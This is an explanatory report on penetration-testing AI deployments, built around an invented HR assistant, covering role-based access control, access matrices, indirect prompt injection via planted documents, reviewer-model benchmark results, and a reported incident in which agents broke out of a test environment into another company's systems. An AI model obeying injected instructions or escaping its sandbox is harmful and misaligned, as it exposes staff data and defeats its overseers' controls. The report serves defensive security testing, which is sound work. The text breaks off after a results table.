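# Penetration testing of AI systems: testing roles, tool permissions and model interfaces after the network test

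## Penetration tests and the parts of an AI deployment

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, within an agreed scope, to find weaknesses and show their effect. Firms that handle payment cards must run one at least once a year, and many other organisations run them by choice or because a customer asks. An organisation that deploys an AI system usually also starts with an ordinary test of its network and the application around the AI.

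Testers developed their methods on software in which programmers decide in advance which data each screen leads to. In an AI deployment, a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) stands between the user and the data, and it may look things up or change records on the user's behalf. Checking whether each user role can still reach only what it should therefore takes a follow-on test, a second penetration test that covers what the first network and application test left out.

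### Test, scan and audit

*CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the test as a way to gain assurance in a system by trying to breach its security with an adversary's tools. The US standards institute NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) agrees on the core definition and adds that most testers look for combinations of weaknesses, because two or three together can give more access than any one alone. The guide divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Discovery and attack repeat, because testers who gain a foothold start looking around again from there.

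A vulnerability scan costs much less than a penetration test, and buyers confuse the two. *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), from the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, compares them. A scan is mostly automatic, takes seconds or minutes per machine, and is required every quarter. It produces a list of potential risks. A penetration test is mostly manual and can take weeks, and the tester goes on to exploit weaknesses that a scan only lists as possible. A scanner matches the software it finds on each machine against a database of known flaws. As NIST points out, it therefore checks each flaw in isolation and cannot detect when several minor ones add up to a serious one. It also cannot test a rule specific to one company, such as a rule that managers may not see salaries, because no database of known flaws has an entry for it.

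An audit checks whether an organisation meets a stated standard, mostly by reading policies, configurations and logs and interviewing people. NIST calls the reading "examination" and distinguishes it from testing, which is hands-on work with the system. Testing is often more accurate, but it is less likely than examination to find weaknesses in policy and configuration, because testers have limited time and tend to avoid anything that might bring the system down. This matters for access rules, because if nobody has written down who may read which records, a tester can show that a record is reachable but can't say that it shouldn't be.

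Penetration tests and audits should inform each other, but often don't. *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, a survey of the testing market, criticized ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, for treating the penetration test as one control among others, so that its results went unused as evidence about the rest. In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr found that the industry's failures occurred at the beginning and end of an engagement, and that clients received ambiguous and inconsistent services. A reader therefore learns little from the label "penetration test" without reading the test's scope.

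Even a well-scoped penetration test can miss vulnerabilities. The US General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing and property agency, states in *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024) that the tests are not exhaustive and cannot prove that a system has no vulnerabilities.

### What network and application tests examine

GSA lists fifteen types of penetration test, although it gives the total as fourteen. They include wireless network tests and physical break-ins. An AI deployment will normally have had a network test and an application test.

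In a network test, the tester first looks for hosts, the machines that answer on the network. On each one, the tester looks for open ports, the numbered channels on which the host accepts connections. The tester then identifies the service behind each port, such as a web server or a database, and its version. Old versions have published flaws, which the tester tries to exploit. The tester's inventory of the network is seldom complete, because a machine that is switched off or behind a firewall may not answer.

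The tester also checks segmentation, the division of a network into parts that should not be able to reach one another. The tester starts from a part that the organisation believes is cut off and tries to reach another. In a large network, the PCI Security Standards Council accepts testing of a representative sample of segments, as long as the tester covers every type of barrier in use.

An application test examines what the software does with a request once a connection exists. Testers check whether a visitor can type something into a form that the database will run as a command. They also check whether one user can take over another's session, the mechanism by which a website remembers who has signed in. Finally, they examine business logic, the organisation's own rules as the software carries them out, such as a rule that nobody approves their own leave. GSA describes business logic assessment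 as manual work on weaknesses that automated tools cannot test effectively. Of the items on GSA's list, it comes closest to testing who may access what.

Application testers already test roles. The PCI Security Standards Council wants the tester to have an account for every role, including roles with no right to see card data, and to try to get beyond the access each one allows. Where a website relies on an application programming interface (API), an entry point that other programs call, the Council recommends testing the API separately from the website. But it also says that bought-in web software typically doesn't need an application test, because the buyer isn't responsible for its source code, and that a network test and a configuration check are enough. This exception could cover many AI products. A company that bought a finished assistant and followed this advice exactly would never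 test what the assistant does for each role.

The result also depends on how much the tester knows beforehand. In a black-box test the client gives the tester no information, in a white-box test the tester gets everything, including the source code, and a grey-box test lies between the two. A black-box test is less realistic than it sounds, because real attackers may spend months learning a system, while testers have only a few weeks and would spend most of that time finding out what the client could have told them at the start. The PCI Security Standards Council sees very little value in black-box tests for card systems. GSA's standard is a grey-box test in which the tester gets a network diagram, the system's security plan and one account for each role.

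A test can examine roles only if the testers have those accounts. GSA's own annual test for many low- and moderate-impact systems covers a sample of external interfaces and involves no signing in. It is a respectable penetration test, but it doesn't show what a signed-in employee can see.

### The HR assistant and the path of a request

This report uses one invented example throughout. A company gives its staff an HR assistant, a chat window on the internal website. The assistant has three user roles. Employees may see their own leave balance and personnel record. Managers may also see the leave balances of the people who report to them and approve their leave. HR officers may read any record and change salaries. The assistant has four tools: look up leave balance, read personnel record, approve leave, and change salary. It can also search a document store that holds the leave policy, which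 everyone may read, and disciplinary letters, which only HR may read.

The company rents access to a language model that a provider runs. It connects with an API key, a secret string sent with every call to identify the customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), written by the testing firm Schellman, divides responsibilities between the provider and the customer. The provider secures its own endpoints and network and handles some of the privacy concerns. The customer must protect the key, handle the model's output safely, and keep logs. A company that hosts its own model must also secure access to it, and one that trains or fine-tunes a model is also responsible for the training data.

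Suppose a manager, Dana, asks the assistant how much leave Tom has left and whether it can approve his week off in June if the policy allows.

Dana has signed in with her company account. This step is authentication, which establishes who is asking. Authorization is a separate step that decides what that person or program may do. The application, ordinary code on the company's web server, receives her message together with her session, so at this stage the system can reliably identify the sender as Dana and her role as manager.

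The application then assembles the prompt, which is the text given to the model. The prompt contains the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, a description of each tool, and Dana's question. It may also include a line stating that the user is a manager, but her role is then only part of the text. The application sends the prompt to the provider with the API key, which identifies the company but doesn't prove who Dana is.

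The model replies with a request to search the document store for the leave policy. The application runs the search and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, a step known as retrieval. Many systems search before they first call the model, with the same effect. With the policy in its input, the model produces a tool call, a structured request for outside software to do something, in this case to look up Tom's leave balance. The model does not access the HR database itself. Code on the company's side receives the tool call and passes it to the backend, the systems that hold the records, and the backend acts under some account. The chat window doesn't show whether that account is Dana's own or a shared one that belongs to the assistant and can do everything any user can do.

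The balance goes back into the model's input. The model then makes a second tool call to approve the leave and writes a reply, which the application displays to Dana. The display is part of the path too, since a browser may run the reply as code if the application handles it carelessly.

Dana asked one question, and the model chose the steps. The assistant is therefore an agent, a language model that chooses actions and carries them out over several steps using connected tools. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes software-security advice. *AI security testing*, part of its open guide, the AI Exchange, lists dynamic tool use and multi-step execution that can vary between runs among the traits that set agents apart for a tester. For example, Dana's colleague could type the same question and set off a different sequence of tool calls.

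The path also shows where an attacker can get in. The model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, so text from the wrong source may steer it. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a message or a tool result. OWASP notes that the attacker in such cases is typically not the person using the system, and gives the example of a support ticket with instructions in white letters on a white background. Anyone who can add a file to the HR assistant's document store may be able to inject instructions into Dana's conversation.

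Many deployments therefore add a guardrail, a filter or second model that reviews inputs, outputs or actions and may block them. Guidance for conventional penetration tests and guidance for AI tests differ on how to treat these filters. The PCI Security Standards Council advises clients to keep protective filters from interfering during a penetration test, so that the tester learns whether the service underneath would hold if the filter failed. OWASP tells testers of prompt injection to send their inputs through the same filters as in production. Both approaches have good reasons behind them, but a report that doesn't say which one the tester used is hard to interpret, because "no attack succeeded" could mean that the system is sound or only that the filter protected a weak one.

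### Three strategies and the questions between them

OWASP divides security testing of AI systems into three strategies. Conventional security testing is the ordinary penetration test. Model performance validation runs the model on inputs with known correct outputs and checks the results against acceptance criteria, which can reveal tampering with the model or its training data. AI security testing simulates attacks on the model to see whether it withstands them.

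The division is sensible, but its parts can all miss some of the questions that matter most for the HR assistant. For example, an employee might ask, politely and in plain words, what a colleague earns, and get the answer. A tester working from a library of attacks may never try this request, because it isn't an attack. Performance validation would catch the problem only if someone had put that request into the test set with a refusal as the correct output, and test sets tend to consist of things the assistant is supposed to do. The conventional tester may well have tried the personnel-record page as an employee and correctly found that access was refused, but the assistant reached the record by a different route.

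Other questions are in the same position. One is whether the code that receives a tool call checks the user's role or assumes that any call from the model is justified. Another is whether a search of the document store leaves out documents the current user may not read. A third is which account the backend uses to change a salary. All three concern authorization in ordinary software, which suggests that they belong in the conventional test, but they arise only because a model now sits between the user and that software.

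OWASP covers much of this further down the same page. It tells testers to send tool calls straight to the access-control layer without going through the model, to query the search index with different users' credentials, and to combine AI tests with conventional ones. These procedures cover more than OWASP's headline definition, so buyers who order "AI security testing" based on that definition may receive only a few thousand hostile prompts and a score.

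In *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa argue that adversarial testing of AI belongs within the testing regime that software has had for four decades, and that separate processes waste money. They examine three features that supposedly set AI apart and find each in older software. Software flaws can kill, as they did in the 1980s when flaws in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths. Automatic brakes have to cope with conditions nobody foresaw, and ordinary programs can also be unpredictable.

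Spring and Bawa's argument is weakest on unpredictability. It relies partly on Rice's theorem, which limits what anyone can prove about programs in general and has little to do with chance. Their better example is the race condition, a flaw that appears only when operations happen in a certain order. But race conditions are defects that engineers try to remove, whereas developers commonly make language models vary from one run to the next on purpose. Spring and Bawa seem largely right about the authorization questions, though. Whether the salary tool refuses a call made on an employee's behalf has one correct answer, and a software tester in 1995 would have known how to check it, but somebody has to include that check in the test's scope.

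### A clean network test of the HR assistant

Suppose the company commissions a network test of the assistant and the test produces no findings. The table shows what the company has learned about each part.

| Part | What the clean result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web application | Only the intended ports answered, and the tester found no exploitable flaw in the server software | Whether each role receives only its own data |
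| Document store | The tester could not reach it directly from the office network | Whether a search for an employee returns files meant for HR |
| Tools and HR database | The database accepted connections from the application server and refused the tester's | Whether anything checks the role before a salary changes |
| Hosted model | Usually nothing, since the provider's machines lie outside the scope | Whether injected text can steer the tool calls |
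| API key | At most, that the tester did not come across it on an exposed machine | Who can use it, and for what |

The middle column is useful because testing roles would be pointless if the whole office could open the database directly and bypass the assistant. The blank entry for the hosted model is consistent with scoping guidance and is not an oversight by the tester. GSA treats connections to third parties as out of scope until the third party agrees, and the PCI Security Standards Council also allows the scope to exclude a hosting provider's infrastructure.

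But the employee who asked about a colleague's pay was signed in on a company laptop. The request went to the right port on a fully patched server, which queried the database over the one connection that the firewall permits. Every control that the network test examined worked, and the salary still reached the wrong person. Good segmentation can even make the application code more important, because if the application server is the only machine that can reach the HR database, every decision about who may see what depends on the code that runs there.

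An application test with one account per role comes closer, since the tester at least logs in as an employee, a manager and an HR officer. On a conventional HR website, the tester could then compare which pages each role can open. The salary page, for instance, would open only for the HR officer. The assistant has one page with a text box, and all three roles are supposed to be able to open it, so comparing page access would not distinguish them.

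## Role-based access control and how its testing differs from network and application testing

The HR assistant's three roles differ in what actions they allow and whose records they may access. Companies usually write such rules as role-based access control (RBAC). Administrators grant permissions to roles and assign roles to users, and a user may do only what an active role allows. To test the roles, a tester sends requests as each one and compares the results with the rules.

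### The formal model

RBAC got its formal description from two researchers at NIST. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, objected to systems that let users decide who else may open the files under their control. They thought this wrong for organisations whose staff work with data they don't own. A hospital doctor, for example, may prescribe medicine but may not pass that power on to a nurse. Their model has three rules:

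1. exec(s, t) ⇒ AR(s) ≠ ∅
2. AR(s) ⊆ RA(s)
3. exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s))

Here s is a subject, roughly a signed-in user, and t is a transaction, a program together with the data it works on. The expression exec(s, t) means s can run t. AR(s) is the role s is currently using, RA(s) is the set of roles s may take on, and TA gives the transactions that belong to a role. So a user can run a transaction only if they have an active role, an administrator has given them that role, and the transaction belongs to it.

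A user needs the right role to run a transaction, but having that role doesn't guarantee that the user can run it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a trainee who holds the supervisor role with some of its powers withheld.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, rebuilt the model from four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). A permission is an approval to use one or more objects in a particular way, such as reading a file. A session belongs to a single user for as long as it lasts, and in it the user activates some or all of their roles. Two relations connect the sets. User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, records who holds which role, and permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, records what each role may do. The access rule is then:

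session s may use permission p ⇔ some role r in roles(s) has (p, r) ∈ PA

where roles(s) may contain only roles that UA gives to the session's user. In words, a user may do something if at least one of their active roles has permission for it. Dana may look up a leave balance through the assistant if her session has the manager role active and the manager role has that permission. With a second role active, she would have the permissions of both.

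The simplest version leaves out sessions, so every role a person holds is always active. *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies* (2016) uses this version in the form auth(u, p) = ∃r : (u, r) ∈ UR ∧ (r, p) ∈ PA, where UR is the user assignment. A tester should find out which version an application follows, because under the simplest one an HR officer who also runs a team has both sets of permissions in every conversation.

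A user in these models is a human being, although Sandhu and colleagues note that the idea could extend to autonomous agents. This leaves open whether the HR assistant is a user with roles of its own. If requests reach the HR database only under the assistant's account, the database applies the access rule to the assistant, and Dana's role doesn't affect the result.

Sandhu and colleagues also add role hierarchies, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. Managers and HR officers can both do what employees can do, so both roles sit above the employee role. Placing HR above managers because HR officers see the most would also give HR officers the managers' power to approve leave, which the company never meant them to have.

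Separation of duty stops one person from holding powers that together would make fraud easy. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the static form as a set of roles and a number n of at least 2, where no user may hold n or more roles from the set. With the set {manager, HR officer} and n = 2, nobody could be both. The company might find this awkward, because its head of HR manages the HR officers and has to approve their leave.

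The dynamic form lets one person hold both roles but not activate them at the same time. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a cashier who is also a supervisor and must drop the cashier role, and so close the cash drawer, before acting as supervisor. But in a chat assistant, if the head of HR reads some salaries and then switches to the manager role in the same conversation, the salaries may still be in the text that the application sends to the model. A company that relies on dynamic separation should test what happens to the conversation when the role changes.

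The 2001 RBAC proposal requires a core model and makes role hierarchies and both forms of separation of duty optional. According to NIST, the US standards committee INCITS adopted the proposal as standard 359 in 2004. ANSI, the US national standards body, reports that INCITS republished the standard in 2012 and has since reaffirmed it.

The proposed core requires a conforming system to be able to list a given user's roles but doesn't require it to list a given role's permissions, an omission that matters to testers. Ferraiolo and colleagues call the second list highly desirable but leave it out because many well-accepted products can't produce it. Sandhu and colleagues had described the same problem in Unix, where finding a group's members is easy but finding what the group can open generally means searching the entire file system.

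A company may therefore be unable to generate a list of what its roles permit. Even if it can, testers shouldn't judge the system against that list, because it only shows what the system currently allows. If an administrator mistakenly gave employees the power to change salaries, the list would include that power, and a test based on it would pass.

### Own records and other people's

The access rule grants permissions based only on a user's active roles, so two people with the same active roles always have the same permissions. It therefore cannot express "employees may read their own record". If Tom and Aisha both hold only the employee role, either both can read Tom's record or neither can, depending on whether that role has permission to read it.

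An administrator could work around this by creating a private role for each employee, with one member and permission to read one record. In a company of 800 people, that adds 800 roles and more changes whenever somebody moves to a different manager, which is the kind of work RBAC was meant to avoid.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's transactions offer a neater solution, because the developer ties each program to its data when writing it. A "show my record" transaction would take no name and would look up the record of whoever had signed in, so every employee could safely have it. But this only moves the comparison between user and record into the program, where somebody still has to test it. It also doesn't suit the HR assistant's tool for reading records, which has to accept a name because HR officers use it to look up anyone's record.

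The usual remedy is to add a condition to the role. The condition may concern attributes, which are facts about the user or the record, such as a department. It may also concern a relationship between the two, such as "manages". If rel(u, o) stands for the relationship between user u and the person whose record is o, the rule becomes:

u may do operation x to o ⇔ u has an active role r for which the policy allows (r, x, rel(u, o))

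Access control still uses roles, but roles alone no longer determine access. According to *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026), a role is one kind of attribute, and RBAC is still widely used because it fits how enterprises are organised. Standards have moved in a similar direction. Route Fifty (2011), a news site, reported on a draft revision in which a role would set the maximum privileges and individual circumstances would narrow them. INCITS's *Role Based Access Control – Policy Enhanced* (2012), a companion to standard 359, provides a framework for combining roles with dynamic constraints.

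Suppose the HR assistant's company also decides that HR officers may not change their own salaries. Roles alone can't enforce this rule either. Ferraiolo and Kuhn discuss a similar rule, under which the same person may both initiate and authorize payments but may not authorize a payment he or she initiated. They note that the system must then check the user's identity as well as the role. They call this dynamic separation of duty, but the dynamic separation in the 2001 proposal is a different rule, which limits the roles a person may use together. It wouldn't help here because an HR officer needs only one role to raise her own pay.

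### The 36 cells

An access matrix is a table that shows whether each role is allowed to perform each operation on each object. The HR assistant has three roles and four operations, one for each tool. To keep the table small, the columns group records by whether they belong to the user, the user's team or anyone else. A manager's team is the people who report to her, while an employee's or HR officer's team is the colleagues with the same manager. The matrix has 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 cells.

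| Role | Operation | Own | Own team's | Anyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Look up leave balance | allow | deny | deny |
| Employee | Read personnel record | allow | deny | deny |
| Employee | Approve leave | deny | deny | deny |
| Employee | Change salary | deny | deny | deny |
| Manager | Look up leave balance | allow | allow | deny |
| Manager | Read personnel record | allow | deny | deny |
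| Manager | Approve leave | deny | allow | deny |
| Manager | Change salary | deny | deny | deny |
| HR officer | Look up leave balance | allow | allow | allow |
| HR officer | Read personnel record | allow | allow | allow |
| HR officer | Approve leave | deny | deny | deny |
| HR officer | Change salary | deny | allow | allow |

Employees have 2 allow cells, managers have 4 and HR officers have 8, for a total of 14. The other 22 cells are deny cases, in which the system should refuse the request.

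To fill in the table, the company has to make decisions that it may have avoided so far. For example, the rule "Managers can see their team's leave" doesn't specify whether Dana may also open Tom's personnel record. The company has to decide this, because otherwise the tester's findings will be based on a guess.

The company can also get the policy wrong. The table allows two HR officers to raise each other's salaries. If both raises go through, a role test will count them as correct, and only a person reading the table is likely to notice the problem.

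Six staff records and three logins are enough to cover every cell. Tom and Aisha report to Dana, and a third employee, Piotr, reports to another manager. Ruth and Sam are HR officers who share a manager. The tester signs in as Tom and asks about Tom, Aisha and Piotr, then as Dana and asks about Dana, Tom and Piotr, and finally as Ruth and asks about Ruth, Sam and Tom. The records should be invented, since some requests will change salaries if a control fails.

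The 22 deny cases are where the harm lies, but testing only those would miss false denials, where the assistant refuses a request that the policy allows. An assistant that refused every request would pass all 22 and score 61% on the full matrix. It would also satisfy Ferraiolo and Kuhn's first and third rules, which only define when a user can't do something. Staff who meet enough false denials will go back to emailing HR or borrow a login that works.

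Allow cases also help the tester tell a working role check from a broken tool. If the tester asks for a salary change as Tom and then as Dana, and the assistant refuses both, the role check may be working, or the salary tool may be broken or disconnected from the test database. If Ruth can then change Tom's salary with the same tool, the tester can rule out a tool that is broken for everyone. The tester can make this comparison for every operation in the table because each has at least one allow cell.

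The 36 cells don't cover people with two roles, who need rows of their own. Someone with both the manager and HR officer roles active would have 9 allow cells, because the manager role adds approval of their own team's leave to the HR officer's 8. The table also doesn't cover the order of events, such as a rule that Dana may approve leave only after checking that Tom has enough days left. Sandhu and colleagues placed control over sequences of operations outside RBAC, to be added on top of it. This gap matters more when an assistant chooses its own steps, because it may skip the balance check that a website could have forced Dana to make first.

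Larger systems have far larger tables. Sandhu and colleagues describe systems with hundreds or thousands of roles. With 200 roles, 50 tools and the same three relationships, the table has 30,000 cells, and the company has to automate the test or test only the cells where a wrong answer would do the most damage.

### Where the right answer comes from

A network tester can recognise most findings without knowing anything about the company. A server with a published flaw, for example, is a weakness in any organisation.

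A forbidden request that succeeds looks like a normal one. When Aisha reads Tom's record through the assistant, the database runs the same query as it does for Ruth, the server reports success, and the log may show an ordinary entry. The tester knows the request should have been refused only because it is marked "deny" in the matrix.

A network tester who checks segmentation also needs the client to say which parts of the network should be separate. But that list is usually short, while every result in a role test depends on the company's own rules.

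AppSec Labs, a testing firm, asks its clients to describe which roles should reach which functions. Like the PCI Security Standards Council, it wants an account for every role, but it also asks for at least two accounts at the same privilege level with access to different data. If the client can't supply an account for a role, the firm reports that part of the matrix as untested rather than assuming it is sound. This is a good habit, because otherwise readers couldn't tell whether a role such as the HR officer had passed or been skipped.

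The table compares the three kinds of test as buyers usually meet them.

| | Network test | Application test | Role test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | A machine that can reach the network, usually without signing in | The application's pages and forms, signed out and signed in | Signed in as each role in turn |
| Accounts needed | Often none | Ideally one per role | One per role, a second at the same level, and records with known relationships to each user |
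| Source of the right answer | Lists of published flaws, and the client's list of separated networks | Known types of software flaw, and whatever business rules the tester learns | An access matrix that the organisation has approved |
| Automation | Scanners do much of the searching, and people do most of the exploiting | Scanners find some input flaws, and people test the business rules | Scripts can send the requests and compare results, but people must write the matrix |
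| Typical finding | An old service with a published flaw | A form field whose contents the database runs as a command | An employee who can read a colleague's salary |

As the automation row shows, role tests can be automated once somebody has written the matrix. A script can then sign in as Tom and send the same requests every night. Most of the slow manual work that role tests are known for goes into finding out the rules. IBM has described ways to automate tests for privilege escalation in web applications.

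### Two ways to describe a failure

Privilege escalation means getting more access than one should have. OWASP's *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)* distinguishes vertical escalation, where a user reaches resources meant for more privileged accounts, from horizontal escalation, where a user reaches the resources of a similar account, such as another customer's in an online bank. In the HR assistant, Tom changing a salary would be vertical escalation, and Aisha reading Tom's leave balance would be horizontal.

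OWASP's list of the main risks in programming interfaces describes failures by the missing check. In broken function-level authorization, the software doesn't check whether the user may use an operation at all. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* describes interfaces that rely on the calling program to use administrative functions only when appropriate, so an ordinary user who discovers such a function can call it. *Broken Function Level Authorization* warns testers against judging whether a function is administrative by its web address alone.

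Broken object-level authorization occurs when software checks whether a user may perform an operation but not whether they may perform it on a particular object, according to Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* explains that the server often relies on an identifier sent from the user's side to decide which object to open. ISACA, a professional body for auditors and security staff, calls this the most common and damaging weakness of its kind. The evidence for that ranking is limited, however, because OWASP's call for data drew too few responses for a useful statistical analysis, according to Invicti's *What's missing from the OWASP API Security Top 10 2023*.

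Vertical failures are often function-level and horizontal ones are often object-level, but not always. If Dana reads Tom's personnel record, the escalation is vertical, because only HR officers may read other people's records. But she is allowed to use the reading tool on her own record, so the missing check is at the object level. If Ruth changes her own salary, the failure is again at the object level, but neither "vertical" nor "horizontal" describes it well, because she hasn't reached anybody else's data.

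Knowing which check was missing is more useful for repairing the system. In 12 of the 22 deny cases, the role may not use the operation on any record, so a function-level check is enough. These are the employee's six cases for approving leave and changing salaries, the manager's three for changing salaries, and the HR officer's three for approving leave. The other 10 cases need an object-level check. Four are the employee's, five are the manager's and one is the HR officer's.

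If a developer built correct function-level checks but no object-level checks, every employee could read every colleague's personnel record, and Ruth could raise her own salary. The assistant would still appear to enforce roles, because all 14 allow cases would work and Tom's attempt to change a salary would fail.

*OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* recommends considering an object-level check in every function that looks up data with an identifier from the user. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* advises developers to take identifiers from the session instead of relying on those the client sends. In the HR assistant, the model infers the identifier from the conversation and writes it into the tool call, so the identifier deserves no more trust than one a user typed. The software can still take Aisha's identity from the session and compare it with the record she requests.

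### What good application testers already do

Published guidance suggests that little of this is new to experienced application testers. A web testing handbook available through Packt starts its access control testing by establishing what different levels of user may do and which data users at the same level may see. OWASP's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema (OTG-AUTHZ-002)*, an archived version of the test, already had testers work through the functions and requests for each role they held. Y-Security's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema* (2026), a newer copy on the testing firm's site, mainly checks that authorization works for signed-in users and roles, both horizontally and vertically.

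The accounts, the matrix and the distinction between functions and objects all carry over from application testing, so a company with a good application tester doesn't need a new kind of specialist to draw up the 36 cells. The differences are in how the tester sends a request and reads the result.

On a conventional website, the tester can list the requests. Reading a record takes one request containing the record's number, so the tester can change the number and resend it. In the chat window, no single request tests a cell. Aisha can ask for Tom's salary by name, or ask what the newest person on Dana's team earns. She can also ask whether Tom earns more than she does, or ask for the average salary of a group that contains only the two of them. Either of the last two answers would reveal something about Tom's pay without stating it. The tester has to choose a sample of wordings, and a pass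 covers only that sample.

People also refer to each other imprecisely in conversation. If the company employs two Toms, Dana may ask about the one on her team and the model may look up the other. She would then see a balance she isn't permitted to see under the matrix, without anyone having attacked the system. A tester would be less likely to encounter this on a website, because the manager's page would list only her own team.

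The results are also harder to read. A website that refuses a request normally returns an error code that a script can recognise, but the assistant returns a paragraph of text. It may decline the request but mention the salary in its explanation, or it may make up a figure that looks like a leak. If it tells Dana that it has approved Piotr's leave, the tester has to check the HR database, because the model can describe an approval that never happened. The answer may also change between attempts, so testing each cell once isn't enough.

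For these reasons it makes sense to run the matrix twice. In one run, the tester bypasses the model, as OWASP's AI Exchange advises, and sends each tool call directly, using the session of the role being tested. Each cell then has one right answer, and the usual application testing methods work. In the other run, the tester makes the requests in ordinary language through the chat window.

The two runs can give different results. If Dana's request for Tom's balance succeeds as a direct call but fails in the chat, the assistant has produced a false denial, and the fault lies somewhere between her message and the tool. It is more serious if, in a deny cell, the assistant refuses the request in the chat but the direct call succeeds. Aisha can't get Tom's record by asking the assistant, at least in the wordings the tester tried, but the code behind the tool would return it. The refusal therefore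 came from the model or a filter around it, and the company has no other control on that path.

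## Can a language model enforce a role boundary?

If only the model blocks a request, the company is relying on it to keep employees out of each other's files. Whether that is good enough depends on how reliably the model follows role rules, and on what happens when someone tries to get around them.

### Three places to put the rule

The easiest place to put the HR assistant's role rule is the prompt. In its standing instructions, the company tells the model that the current user is an employee and that employees may see only their own records. The company then relies on the model to refuse requests for any other records.

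The company can also add a second model as a reviewer. The reviewer receives the policy, the proposed action and some facts about the user, and outputs "allow" or "deny". A few lines of ordinary code run the tool only if the output is "allow".

Or the company can write the whole check in code, so that no model affects the result. The code takes Aisha's identity from her session and looks up her request in the access matrix.

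Deciding whether to allow a request is separate from enforcing that decision. An enforcement point is the part of a system that applies access decisions and that no request can skip. When a model reviews requests, it makes the decision and code enforces it, whereas a code check does both. A rule in the prompt has no enforcement point, because the model that reads the rule also writes the tool calls, and nothing blocks a forbidden call.

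### The argument against a rule in the prompt

Uppala (2026) states the usual objection in *Prompts Don't Protect*: "Instruction following is probabilistic; access control requires guarantees." The argument has three premises: a security control must hold for every request, a model follows a written rule only with some probability, and an attacker chooses the wording and can try again.

The demand that a control hold for every request is too strong. Encryption is a good control even though somebody could guess a 128-bit key at the first attempt, because the probability is 1 in 2¹²⁸ and an attacker can't raise it by phrasing the guess more cleverly. Companies also use malware scanners that miss things every day, because nobody has an exact test for malware. Roles do have an exact test, since the access matrix gives one answer for each of the 36 cells and code can look it up. The demand should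 therefore be narrowed to say that where an exact check is available, a control that is usually right shouldn't be the only one.

There is good evidence that compliance is probabilistic. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to allow or deny the same 160 requests three times, changing only the random seed, the number that starts off the model's random choices. Of the 80 forbidden requests, the model allowed 3 in one run, none in another and 14 in the third. The model was acting as a reviewer, but it received the policy as text in a prompt, as it would in the HR assistant.

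A developer can remove most of this variation by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The same wording then nearly always gets the same answer, so chance enters mainly through the user's choice of wording. The answer can still be wrong. In a separate run at temperature zero, Qwen3.5-9B let through 6 of the 80 forbidden requests. Uppala also used temperature zero, and none of the three models he tested kept fully to a list of permitted tools in its prompt.

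Retrying can raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 100, this is 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, however. A model may refuse some requests no matter how often an attacker tries, but the attacker may also learn from each refusal what to change.

It also matters who the attacker is. Aisha is signed in under her own name, and a hundred questions about Tom would stand out in the logs if anyone read them. An attacker who plants instructions in a document doesn't have to ask any questions. A prompt rule can also fail without an attacker. If 800 employees each ask one forbidden question a month, out of curiosity or by mistake, a 1% failure rate gives an average of eight disclosures a month.

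The company therefore shouldn't rely on the prompt alone to keep Aisha out of Tom's record, though the rule may still reduce disclosures. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) discusses the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test ran without the usual production prompts and filters. According to the incident report, the production prompt and the software around the model can cut the measured tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A similar cut would take the HR assistant from eight disclosures a month to about one a year. But *Subjects, Not Authors* points out that such controls only lower a rate, and that the boundary somebody could enforce held the agents in.

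### How well a second model judges permissions

A reviewer has an easier job than the assistant because it only has to judge a given action. Jing and colleagues built the AuthorizationPairs benchmark to test whether reviewers follow the permission or only react to the kind of action. Each of its fifty scenarios places one operation, with the same amount and recipient, in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. For example, a refund is allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone has revoked the delegation. A reviewer that always allows refunds, or always blocks them, gets half of the contexts wrong.

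Three annotators with security experience labelled the 200 contexts independently. They agreed on 186 and settled the rest by discussion. Forty of the scenarios formed the test set of 160 inputs. If the reviewer answered "allow", the software carried out the operation in a local environment, and separate checks confirmed the effect. Any other output stopped the operation. The table gives the results for all eight configurations.

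| Reviewer | Forbidden operations carried out (of 80) | Lawful operations carried out (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning before it answers | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

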